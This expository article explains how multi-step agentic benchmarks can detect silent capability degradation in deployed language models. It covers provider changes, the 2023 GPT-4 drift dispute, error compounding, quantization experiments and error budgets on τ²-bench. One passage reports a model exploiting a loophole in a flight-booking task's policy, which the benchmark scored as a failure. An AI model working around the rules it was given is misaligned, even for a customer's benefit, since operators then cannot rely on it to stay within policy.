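# Multi-step agentic benchmarks for detecting capability degradation in deployed language models

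## What it means for a deployed model to get worse

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Customers use a deployed model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests and receive replies. The product behind a model's name often changes, though customers tend to assume it is fixed. Providers retrain their models, move them to other machines and rewrite the instructions given to them, usually to improve something, but occasionally the product works less well afterwards. Multi-step agentic benchmarks, in which a model has to carry out whole tasks with software tools, are one way to detect this.

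Customers have some reason to assume that a deployed model stays the same, because providers typically sell version-pinned endpoints, addresses that imply the model behind them will not change. Developers rely on this when they build applications, and regulators who have assessed a model once assume that the same model remains in service. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested for changes by sending a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and where a user might expect the most stability. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details, and one of the two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method detects only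 that output probabilities have changed, so some of the 37 may have been improvements.

### Weights, serving stack and harness

The product a user interacts with has three layers. The innermost layer is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how probable each next token is. The next layer is the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights and turn requests into output. The outermost layer is the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools, runs its tool calls and manages its context, which is the text the model has to work from at each step. A problem in any one layer can lower performance even when the other two are unchanged.

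The weights change when a provider puts a new version behind an old name. A provider may also change the model less openly to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could serve a smaller model under the advertised name, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. An outsider can hardly tell from the text alone. The paper's classifiers, trained to separate quantized from original models, did about as well as chance.

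A numerical bug in the serving stack can make a model worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes operations on some of the company's servers that ran at two different levels of precision, gave conflicting results about which token was most probable, and sometimes lost that token altogether. A single sentence in the harness can also make the model worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* links a 3% drop on one evaluation to a line that capped the length of replies in the system prompt, the standing instruction that the harness puts before every conversation. In all of these cases, the customer gets worse answers from a product whose name has not changed.

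### One task, from first request to final check

A static benchmark is a fixed list of questions that the model answers once each, and a program marks the answers against a key. An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, and a program checks the result.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from an order they have received. A second language model plays the customer. The model under test has the shop's written policy and fifteen tools. It can read or change the shop's database only through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as a search, a file edit or, in this shop, an exchange.

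In the attempt Yao and colleagues print, OpenAI's GPT-4o looked up the customer, the order and the available keyboards. Once the customer had agreed, it called the exchange function for the keyboard, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the customer then brought up the thermostat, GPT-4o found a suitable one and called the exchange function again, but the call failed because the shop exchanges only delivered orders. GPT-4o passed the customer on to a human. The shop's policy allows one exchange call per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first, so the right solution was a single call for both items.

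That attempt, from the first instruction to the final check, is called an episode. The full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results is its trajectory. The check compares the final database with the one state that the correct actions would have produced. The thermostat was missing, so the episode failed. A benchmark's outcome score is the share of its episodes that succeed. Researchers still score τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, this way. For example, *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the episodes whose final state fully satisfies the customer's request, with a limit of 30 turns per episode.

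The trajectory also yields a process error rate, the share of tool calls that fail in a given way, regardless of the episode's outcome. GPT-4o made seven calls, and one returned an error. Some benchmarks set an error budget, the number of failed tool calls they allow before ending an episode. With a budget of zero, this episode would have ended at the thermostat call. But GPT-4o made its mistake two calls earlier, in the keyboard exchange, which returned no error.

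Terminology varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an episode a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This is important for diagnosis because an outcome score measures the two combined.

### What counts as degradation

Capability degradation is a fall in how often a deployed model or product completes a fixed set of tasks, under settings its provider presents as unchanged. The definition includes faults in the serving stack and the harness, which can make a product worse even when the model's weights are intact. It excludes shallower work that results from a customer choosing a faster, shallower mode. Detecting a fall requires a baseline of earlier measurements to compare with the new score.

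A behaviour change is any difference in a model's outputs, such as shorter replies, a different layout or a new way of declining a request, whether or not the model has become less able. Degradation always involves some change in behaviour, but many behaviour changes don't cause any tasks to fail.

Complaints are weak evidence of degradation on their own, because users change as well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, report that sceptics at the time favoured the explanation that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. Users may also attempt harder tasks. Someone who got good small scripts in spring may ask for a whole application by summer, so the new failures are on different tasks. Real faults and shifting use can also occur together. OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming agent Codex and reported a mix of shifts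 in behaviour over time and smaller concrete faults, with no single large cause (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

A fixed set of tasks can become faulty over time. If a shop's exchange function starts to require a reason code that the task description never mentions, every model will fail the task from then on, including one that passed it the day before. Tasks that require a web search have a milder version of this problem because, as Anthropic notes, the correct answer shifts as the pages change. Other tasks are faulty from the start. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a replay of 2,572 failed attempts at simulated banking tasks, which revealed tasks that no correct agent could pass because the expected result either depended on something that the bank's policy and the customer's instructions left open or contradicted them. A task that becomes impossible during monitoring can produce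 a decline in scores, but one that was always impossible cannot, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

A model occasionally fails a task because it finds a better solution than the one the check accepts. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight-booking task and used it to reach a better solution for the customer, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

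### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Events in the summer of 2023 showed how easily a falling score can mislead. Many users were already convinced that GPT-4 had declined when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI openly offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study measured the effect of an announced update. Chauvin and colleagues rightly distinguish this from detecting silent changes.

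Two results from Chen and colleagues received the most attention. On 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", which asked the model to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four because it had mostly stopped writing out any steps. To test programming, Chen and colleagues submitted the models' answers to 50 easy problems directly to LeetCode, a site whose online judge runs code against tests. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June, compared with 22% and 2% of GPT-3.5's. Confino (2023) reported the arithmetic result in *Fortune*, under a headline about ChatGPT going from 98% to 2% accuracy on "a simple math problem" over "just a few months".

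Narayanan and Kapoor found that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that can't tell primes from composites scores 100% if it always answers "yes" and zero if it always answers "no". They then tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models' default answer had changed between versions, but either default scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

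Their other conclusion, that all four versions were equally bad at the task, is slightly too broad, because the March version had some skill on easier numbers. They had left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that no model could succeed by checking only the last digit. The revised edition of the study includes a reply in which the March version correctly says that 16,450 is not prime because it is even.

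The programming result depended on formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but in June GPT-4 put three backquote marks and the word "python" before its code and three more marks after it. A chat window uses these marks to display the code in a box, but the judge that tested the answers could not run code that included them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the newer model's attempt to be helpful had counted against it. They also wrote that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct. That is not quite fair, since the judge did run tests, but marked-up code could not pass them. In the revised edition, Chen and colleagues resolved this by removing everything that was not code and submitting the answers again.

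| Share of answers the judge accepted | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

So GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems over the same three months in which its score dropped by 42 points.

The revised edition reports a drop that is harder to explain away, on a task about "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 leads to 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work step by step and count the happy numbers in a short interval. It was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. The answers ranged from zero to four, so a habit of saying "yes" could not have produced the March score. When the prompt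 didn't ask for step-by-step work, the two versions scored about the same, with 27% in March and 32% in June. The June version had lost the benefit of the steps because it no longer wrote them down. The experiment does not show whether it could still have carried them out if the prompt had been worded differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor would call this a change in behaviour rather than in capability. On their account, a model may have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, they listed prompt sensitivity among the hard problems of evaluation, because it is hard to tell whether a result reflects something intrinsic to the model or is an artefact of the prompt (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). Yet they grant that the effect on users can be much the same as a loss of capability, and that it is little comfort to hear that a different prompt would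 still elicit the ability.

Defining degradation in terms of completed tasks avoids the argument about hidden abilities, but the result then depends on how the check defines completion. GPT-4 improved between March and June if the task is to solve a programming problem for someone reading a chat window, but it got much worse if the task is to produce code that another program will run immediately. Both are reasonable tasks, and a test has to match the one its users care about.

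A harness can affect a model's score because it expects replies in a set format. Chen and colleagues also ran the models inside a ready-made agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, apparently in part because the harness could not parse the March version's replies. In one case, the March version found the right answer, but the harness returned an error message instead.

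A model's answers can change even when its score stays steady. On questions from a medical licensing exam, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June, while its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The update could have caused problems for a customer who relied on particular answers.

Ordinary users could see none of this in 2023. They suspected a decline, then outside researchers published two striking numbers that seemed to support them, and then a second analysis showed that both numbers were much weaker evidence than they had appeared. People who depend on a deployed model need to know which test would have detected a decline, how soon, and at what cost.

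## Why a multi-step test may notice what a question test misses

Small errors compound, so a model that gets slightly worse at every step of a task gets much worse at finishing it. This is the usual argument for multi-step tests, since a decline that barely changes a static benchmark score should be obvious on an agentic one. The arithmetic is right, but it helps much less with monitoring a model than it seems to.

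### The compounding argument

Suppose an episode has n independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the episode. The model then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps and p = 0.99, it succeeds in about 61% of episodes. If p falls to 0.98, it succeeds in about 36%. A static benchmark that tests the same skill one question at a time would show the same degradation as a drop of one point, from 99% to 98%.

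*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. With step accuracy p, the model's success rate falls to s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 35 when p is 0.98, so doubling the error rate roughly halves the length. The paper offers this only as an illustration, because it assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

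The larger drop takes far fewer episodes to detect. By the standard sample-size formula, which a later section covers, a tester who wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction needs about 2,300 questions before the change and 2,300 after it, or 64 episodes before and 64 after. But an episode takes much more work than a question. If every episode stops at its first mistake, the healthy model takes about 40 steps per episode on average and the worse one about 32, so the two sets of 64 episodes average roughly 2,300 model steps each, about the same as the number of questions.

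The two totals are close because both tests have to detect the same change, a rise in the error rate from one step in 100 to two. In 2,300 questions, the tester would expect about 23 errors before the change and 46 after. In 64 episodes, they would expect about 25 failures before and 41 after. Compounding makes the drop look larger, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to detect it. The episodes may even need more, since an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake usually carries on. If all 64 run to the end, they take 3,200 steps, and at each step the model also has to process the history of the episode so far.

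Multi-step tests do even worse when a fault affects only some servers. Suppose one server in ten is faulty, each episode stays on one server, and step accuracy on the faulty server is 0.89. Average step accuracy is again 0.98, but nine in ten episodes are unaffected, so the success rate falls only from 61% to 54%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,050 episodes each time. About 2,300 questions sent to servers at random would still be enough to detect the fault.

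### What happens when the agent can recover

Agents can also usually retry a tool call that returns an error. Suppose an agent may retry each step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first and just as likely to succeed. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps at p = 0.99 and four times in 10,000 at p = 0.98. Over 50 steps, the same fall in accuracy lowers the success rate only from about 99.5% to 98%.

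A tester would now need about 870 episodes each time, or 44,000 model steps, which is 19 times the work of the question test. The process error rate would still double because it includes failed first attempts. An error budget can make the outcome score sensitive again by ending the episode before the retry, an approach tried in experiments with compressed models on τ²-bench.

Real agents repair some of their errors, but not all. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 54.8% of 1,202 errors on the desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% of 201 errors on the web tasks, typically within three. Smaller models can be much worse at repairing errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an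 open 8-billion-parameter model, repaired 18.7% of its erroneous steps on τ²-bench and a multi-turn test of function calls.

If an agent repairs 55% of its errors both before and after the change, the success rate falls from 80% to 64%. The table compares the cases.

| Test | Score before | Score after | Questions or episodes needed each time | Model steps each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 99% | 98% | 2,300 | 2,300 |
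| 50-step episodes, no repair | 61% | 36% | 64 | 2,300 |
| 50-step episodes, agent repairs 55% of errors | 80% | 64% | 118 | 5,000 |
| 50-step episodes, faulty server handles one in ten | 61% | 54% | 1,050 | 40,000 |
| 50-step episodes, one retry at every step | 99.5% | 98% | 870 | 44,000 |

An agent can complete a task despite an unrepaired error, or fail it even after repairing every error. In the runs with errors that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 20.6% of tasks when they repaired no errors, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 60.0% when they repaired all of them. These figures don't establish that repair caused the difference, since easier tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely.

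### Experiments on task length

In the calculations so far, a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families on 100 sequences each, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

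All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences. A model that was equally accurate on every step would fail that often only if its step accuracy were about 95.5% or lower, so Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate over the sequence.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models mostly overcame the effect of length but not that of their own mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by the mistakes.

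Reasoning also let models handle much longer tasks. A separate test gave models many words in one turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, though cost limited these runs to between 20 and 50 sequences per model. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, doubling the errors would lower success on a 50-step episode by about half a point, so a short agentic test can miss a small decline as easily as a static test can.

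Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial. The model has no choice of actions and earns no credit for correcting itself.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used real tool calls. An agent had to follow a hidden chain to a target 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps away, and it could find out each next link only by inspecting the current one. The study covers nine models with up to 671 billion parameters, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and 10,664 trajectories in all, most of them from three simpler kinds of task. These are the tool-task results for the three largest open models:

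| Success on the tool task | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models scored 100% at two steps, and none scored above 33% at sixteen. Mittal concludes that success follows the pⁿ formula, which fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the strongest models' scores on the tool task fell faster than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight steps. With constant step accuracy, it would have scored about 75% at sixteen, but it scored 13%. This may be because step accuracy fell during long tasks. Mittal reports that it averaged 58% in the first third of a trajectory and 44% in the last.

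The individual scores are rough. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 episodes, and 4 successes in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%. Some scores rise with task length, including Qwen2.5-7B's, which went from 7% at four steps to 33% at sixteen. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are also unreliable. Mittal uses an average step reliability of 0.61 to project 42% success over eight steps, although 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The experiment does show that these models, several of them small and none among the strongest of 2026, could do a simple tool task over two steps but mostly failed over sixteen.

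On other tasks, success falls much less steeply as the tasks get longer. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for 23,392 episodes in total. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. The best three models still completed about 80% of the longest tasks. One of them was DeepSeek V3, which scored 27% at sixteen steps in Mittal's chain.

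The kind of work mattered as much as its length. With partial credit, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long.

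Curves like these may not reliably show how the chance of failure changes during an episode. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Ord has since withdrawn this proposal because a better-fitting curve seemed to show that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on.

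*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the combined failure curve can't show whether individual tasks get safer as the agent proceeds. If some tasks are harder than others, and each has its own constant failure rate, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, so the combined curve flattens even though no single task gets safer.

Zhao ran the same problems at two lengths. Each problem was a chain of small calculations, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when tested at 48 and 96 steps. The tasks used no tools, so the size of the effect may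 not carry over to agents.

Researchers often call these declines on longer tasks "degradation" or "decay", but the models did not change during the experiments. Studies of task length test one model on shorter and longer tasks at about the same time, while monitoring repeats the same tasks on different dates. If DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% at four steps and 27% at sixteen every week for a year, its capability would not have degraded in the sense used here.

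Longer tasks can cause a false alarm because they lower a model's success rate even when its step accuracy hasn't changed. If a tester replaces some tasks with longer ones, so that a typical episode has 70 steps instead of 50, the success rate of a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 falls from 61% to 49%.

### What an episode exercises that a question leaves out

The better argument for agentic tests is that some faults affect things a model never does when it answers one short question. Sinha and colleagues tested the two halves of their task separately, asking models only to look up a number or only to add two numbers, and the models were nearly perfect at both. A question test of either skill would have missed the failures that appeared when models had to do both and keep a running total.

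One difference is the length of the context. Every tool result adds text that the model has to read at the next step, so a fault that affects only long inputs can disrupt an episode without affecting answers to short questions. Even a small increase in length can matter. In Zhao's experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

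Tool calls also have to match an exact format, and stray characters can break them, as they did GPT-4's code on LeetCode. In Mittal's study, 21% of trajectories contained a turn that the harness could not parse as a valid action, and the share rose with task length.

Then there is the model's memory of its own reasoning. Many models reason between tool calls, and the harness has to send that reasoning back to them at the next step. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, measured what happens to its M2 model when the harness drops it:

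| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

When a model answers a question in one turn, it has no earlier reasoning to lose, so the question cannot reveal this fault. An agentic test might miss it too. A tester who ran only SWE-bench Verified would have seen a drop of about two points, which is easy to mistake for noise. The pattern may also depend on the setup. Raschka writes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the largest losses in the company's later report were on deep search and software engineering.

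A harness that shortens the history to save money can raise or lower the score on a multi-step test, but it would not affect the answer to a single question. Sinha and colleagues found that models did better when they could see only the most recent turns. Their task needs nothing from the past except the last total, and the cut removed old mistakes. In Mittal's tasks, success fell faster with length when the history was shorter, perhaps because the models lost some of their own useful work.

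Finally, an agent has to respond when something goes wrong, and even models from the same company differ considerably in how often they repair their errors. In the desktop tasks that Duan and colleagues studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was about as large on tasks where all the compared models had made errors.

Suppose a fault lowered one model's repair rate by that much, from 65.9% to 45.6%, while its first-attempt accuracy stayed at 0.98. Under the same simple assumptions, success over 50 steps would fall from 71% to 58%. A static benchmark records only first attempts, so its score would not change, however many questions it contained.

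### Faults that a question test still catches

A static benchmark can cover some of this by including questions about long documents and asking for a single tool call in an exact format. It is also good at detecting faults that make a model's individual answers worse, including many problems with weights and serving stacks.

Differences between companies that host the same open-weight model provide some evidence, though neither benchmark described here involves an agent. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted clear differences between hosts in the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on mathematics competition problems, averaged over 32 runs, although the weights were nominally the same. Durner, summarising the same series of tests, reports that the version on Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 percentage points below the leading host on GPQA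 Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and that the published scores later improved.

These comparisons are between hosts, not dates, but the same causes could equally appear at one host overnight. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) lists quantized weights, custom low-level code and bugs among the reasons that hosts lose accuracy. It now compares each host with its own copy of the model, run from the official weights. Its accuracy index combines function calling, difficult exam questions and a long-context test, so it can detect some faults that short questions miss.

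Question tests also make a fault easier to locate, because they have fewer parts that can break. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at API providers as the largest source of evaluation errors, and reports that the choice of harness greatly affects agentic benchmarks, especially for weaker models. If a score on short questions falls while the questions, prompt and settings stay the same, the tester can look first at the model and the servers. A lower agentic score could also come from the tools, the simulated customer or how the harness manages its history.

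## Experiments with deliberately compressed models

To learn what a test can detect, researchers need a model that has changed in a known way. They can make one by quantizing an open-weight model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits, such as 8, 4 or 2 instead of 16. They then run both versions on the same tasks and compare the scores. The number of bits controls how severe the change is. Users also often suspect providers of quantizing their models.

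Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values (256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 4 at 2 bits). Neighbouring weights, often in groups of 32 or 128, share a scale that fits these values to the group's range. Popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to find a rounding that changes the model's output as little as possible. Most weights still change slightly, which shifts the model's token probabilities.

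The researcher knows how coarse the rounding is but not how much harm it does. If a test shows no drop at 4 bits, either the test missed the harm or there was none. Giving several tests to the same compressed model can help distinguish these cases.

### Question tests and agentic tests on the same model

Few studies have run static and agentic benchmarks on the same compressed model, and two that did so point in opposite directions.

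In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) built ACBench, a collection of 12 tasks in four parts, and ran it on 15 models. In the tool-use part, a model mostly produces single steps, such as a plan or a function call. In the workflow part, it breaks a job into ordered steps. The long-context part consists of questions about long texts. In the last part, "real-world applications", the model acts in 270 small environments, including a simulated science laboratory, text adventure games and sets of working tools.

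Quantizing models to 4 bits reduced performance on tool use and workflow generation by 1% to 3%, and accuracy on real-world applications by 10% to 15%. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, most compression methods had little effect on the larger models, although compression did make it harder to find a single fact in a very long text. These results are roughly consistent with the compounding argument.

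These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The models were small (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and are now old. The environments come in sets of 20 to 90, and a ten-point difference on 60 pass-or-fail tasks can easily arise by chance. The results also depended on the model and the method. On two sets of workflow tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model lost up to half its performance when compressed to 4 bits, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family lost none. Dong and colleagues also found that compression did more harm when a model had to answer in JSON, which most tool calls use, than when it could answer in plain text.

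NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers a newer and larger model, with 120 billion parameters. Its engineers made 4-bit versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super by three methods of choosing the scales and compared each with the 16-bit original. These are four of the twelve scores:

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit, method 1 | 4-bit, method 2 | 4-bit, method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
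| MMLU-ProX (questions in ten languages) | 76.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| AA-LCR (questions about long documents) | 69.0 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| τ³-bench banking (agentic) | 19.5 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

In this experiment, a static multilingual benchmark showed the degradation most clearly. Its score fell by two to four points under every compression method, while the score on the agentic banking tasks changed by less than a point in either direction. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the model completed so few banking tasks. Method 1 lowered the multilingual score by about 4%, and the same proportional loss would lower the banking score by only 0.8 points.

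The same table shows how a provider could in good faith approve a compressed model that has lost some ability. NVIDIA's acceptance rule requires the median ratio of 4-bit to 16-bit scores to be at least 99% and replies to grow by no more than 5%. Method 1 had a median ratio of 100.06% despite losing three points on multilingual questions. NVIDIA then trained the 4-bit model further to imitate the original, and the released version reached a median of 99.62% over 36 benchmarks. Customers who use languages other than English could still notice a loss that the median does not show.

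### Same score, twice the failed calls

Outcome scores can also stay flat while an agent makes many more mistakes along the way. The most detailed evidence comes from *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran six open models on τ²-bench at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

The experiments used two of the benchmark's domains. The retail domain resembles the shop in *τ-bench*. In the telecom domain, the agent works for a phone company, and the simulated customer has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. The agent cannot use these tools and has to ask the customer to use them. Each domain has 114 tasks, and every version of a model attempted each task four times, for 456 episodes per domain. The model that played the customer always ran at 16 bits, so only the agent changed.

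For each domain, Jang and colleagues tracked the process error rate for the kind of mistake common there. In retail, this was a call that referred to a customer or order the system could not find, and in telecom, a call to a tool the agent did not have.

| Domain and model | Success, 16-bit | Success, 4-bit | Process error rate, 16-bit | Process error rate, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Gemma-4-31B | 47.5% | 52.1% | 1.78% | 2.19% |
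| Retail, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 51.8% | 47.6% | 4.18% | 5.65% |
| Retail, Qwen-3.6-27B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 1.70% | 1.58% |
| Retail, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 59.9% | 60.4% | 1.75% | 1.69% |
| **Telecom, Gemma-4-31B** | 66.7% | 65.4% | **19.51%** | **38.26%** |
| Telecom, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.26% | 23.05% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.26% |
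| **Telecom, Qwen-3.5-27B** | 98.2% | 96.3% | **0.26%** | **1.21%** |
| Telecom, Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.61% | 0.43% |

None of the ten outcome scores changed significantly at 4 bits, and five of them rose. The process error rate changed significantly in only two of the ten comparisons, shown in bold. It rose in both, but only Gemma-4-31B's increase was large. That model's calls to unavailable tools grew from 649 to 1,646.

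At 8 bits, no process error rate changed significantly. One outcome score rose by 9.7 points, which Jang and colleagues consider unsurprising among ten comparisons. A tester watching only that model in that domain could easily have taken the rise for a real improvement.

The flat scores do not prove that 4-bit models complete tasks equally often. In seven of the ten comparisons, the data ruled out a change of more than 7.5 points, but a drop of three or four points could have gone unnoticed. The experiment compares two ways of reading the results of the same agentic test. Jang and colleagues did not give these models a static question benchmark, so the experiment cannot show that agentic tests detect quantization better than static ones do.

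One pair of episodes illustrates the extra errors. A customer abroad could not send picture messages. The 4-bit Gemma-4-31B tried to run a messaging check that exists only on the customer's phone, and repeated the call three times after the system replied that there was no such tool. It then questioned the customer, worked out that the phone was stuck on a slow 2G network, and got the customer to change the setting. Messages still failed, so it tried another of the phone's tools six times in a row. The benchmark ended the episode as a failure after these ten failed calls. The 16-bit version reached the same diagnosis, asked the customer to run the checks, and solved the problem without calling any tool it lacked.

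### How an error budget hides failed calls

The episode with the picture messages is unusual because most episodes, even at 4 bits, stay within τ²-bench's budget of ten failed calls. Gemma-4-31B averaged 1.45 failed calls per episode at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits. Both versions recovered from failures equally often, 55% of the time.

To see what a stricter benchmark would have reported, Jang and colleagues calculated success under a budget K, written S(K). This is the share of all episodes that succeeded with no more than K failed tool calls:

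S(K) = (successful episodes with at most K failed calls) ÷ (all episodes)

Suppose a tester runs ten episodes before a change and ten after, and seven succeed in each set. The table lists the failed calls in each successful episode.

| | Failed calls in the seven successes | S(10) | S(5) | S(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| After | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 70% | 50% | 30% |

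With a budget of ten, the two versions score the same. With a budget of two, the first loses one success and the second loses four, leaving a 30-point gap.

In Gemma-4-31B's telecom results, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions widened as the budget tightened, from 1.3 points at a budget of ten to 7.5 points at five and 16.7 points at two. In the other nine comparisons, tightening the budget from ten to two widened the gap by 0.2 points at most. The calculation uses logs that a benchmark already keeps, so it requires no new episodes.

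The only large positive result comes from one model in one domain, and Jang and colleagues calculated it from episodes played under the ten-error budget. They say that a rerun with a tighter budget would be the decisive test. The budget explains only part of the flat score. The 4-bit version used up all ten errors in 46 episodes, compared with 5 for the original, and all 46 failed. Those 41 extra episodes are 9% of the total, but the outcome score fell by only 1.3 points, so the agent would probably have failed many of them anyway.

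Whether the 4-bit Gemma counts as degraded depends on what its user can tolerate. If a product lets an agent fail ten times, the model completes about as many tasks as before but makes 29% more tool calls. It completes far fewer tasks if the product stops the agent after two failures. An agent that places orders or moves money may have even less room for error, since a wrong action can be impossible to undo.

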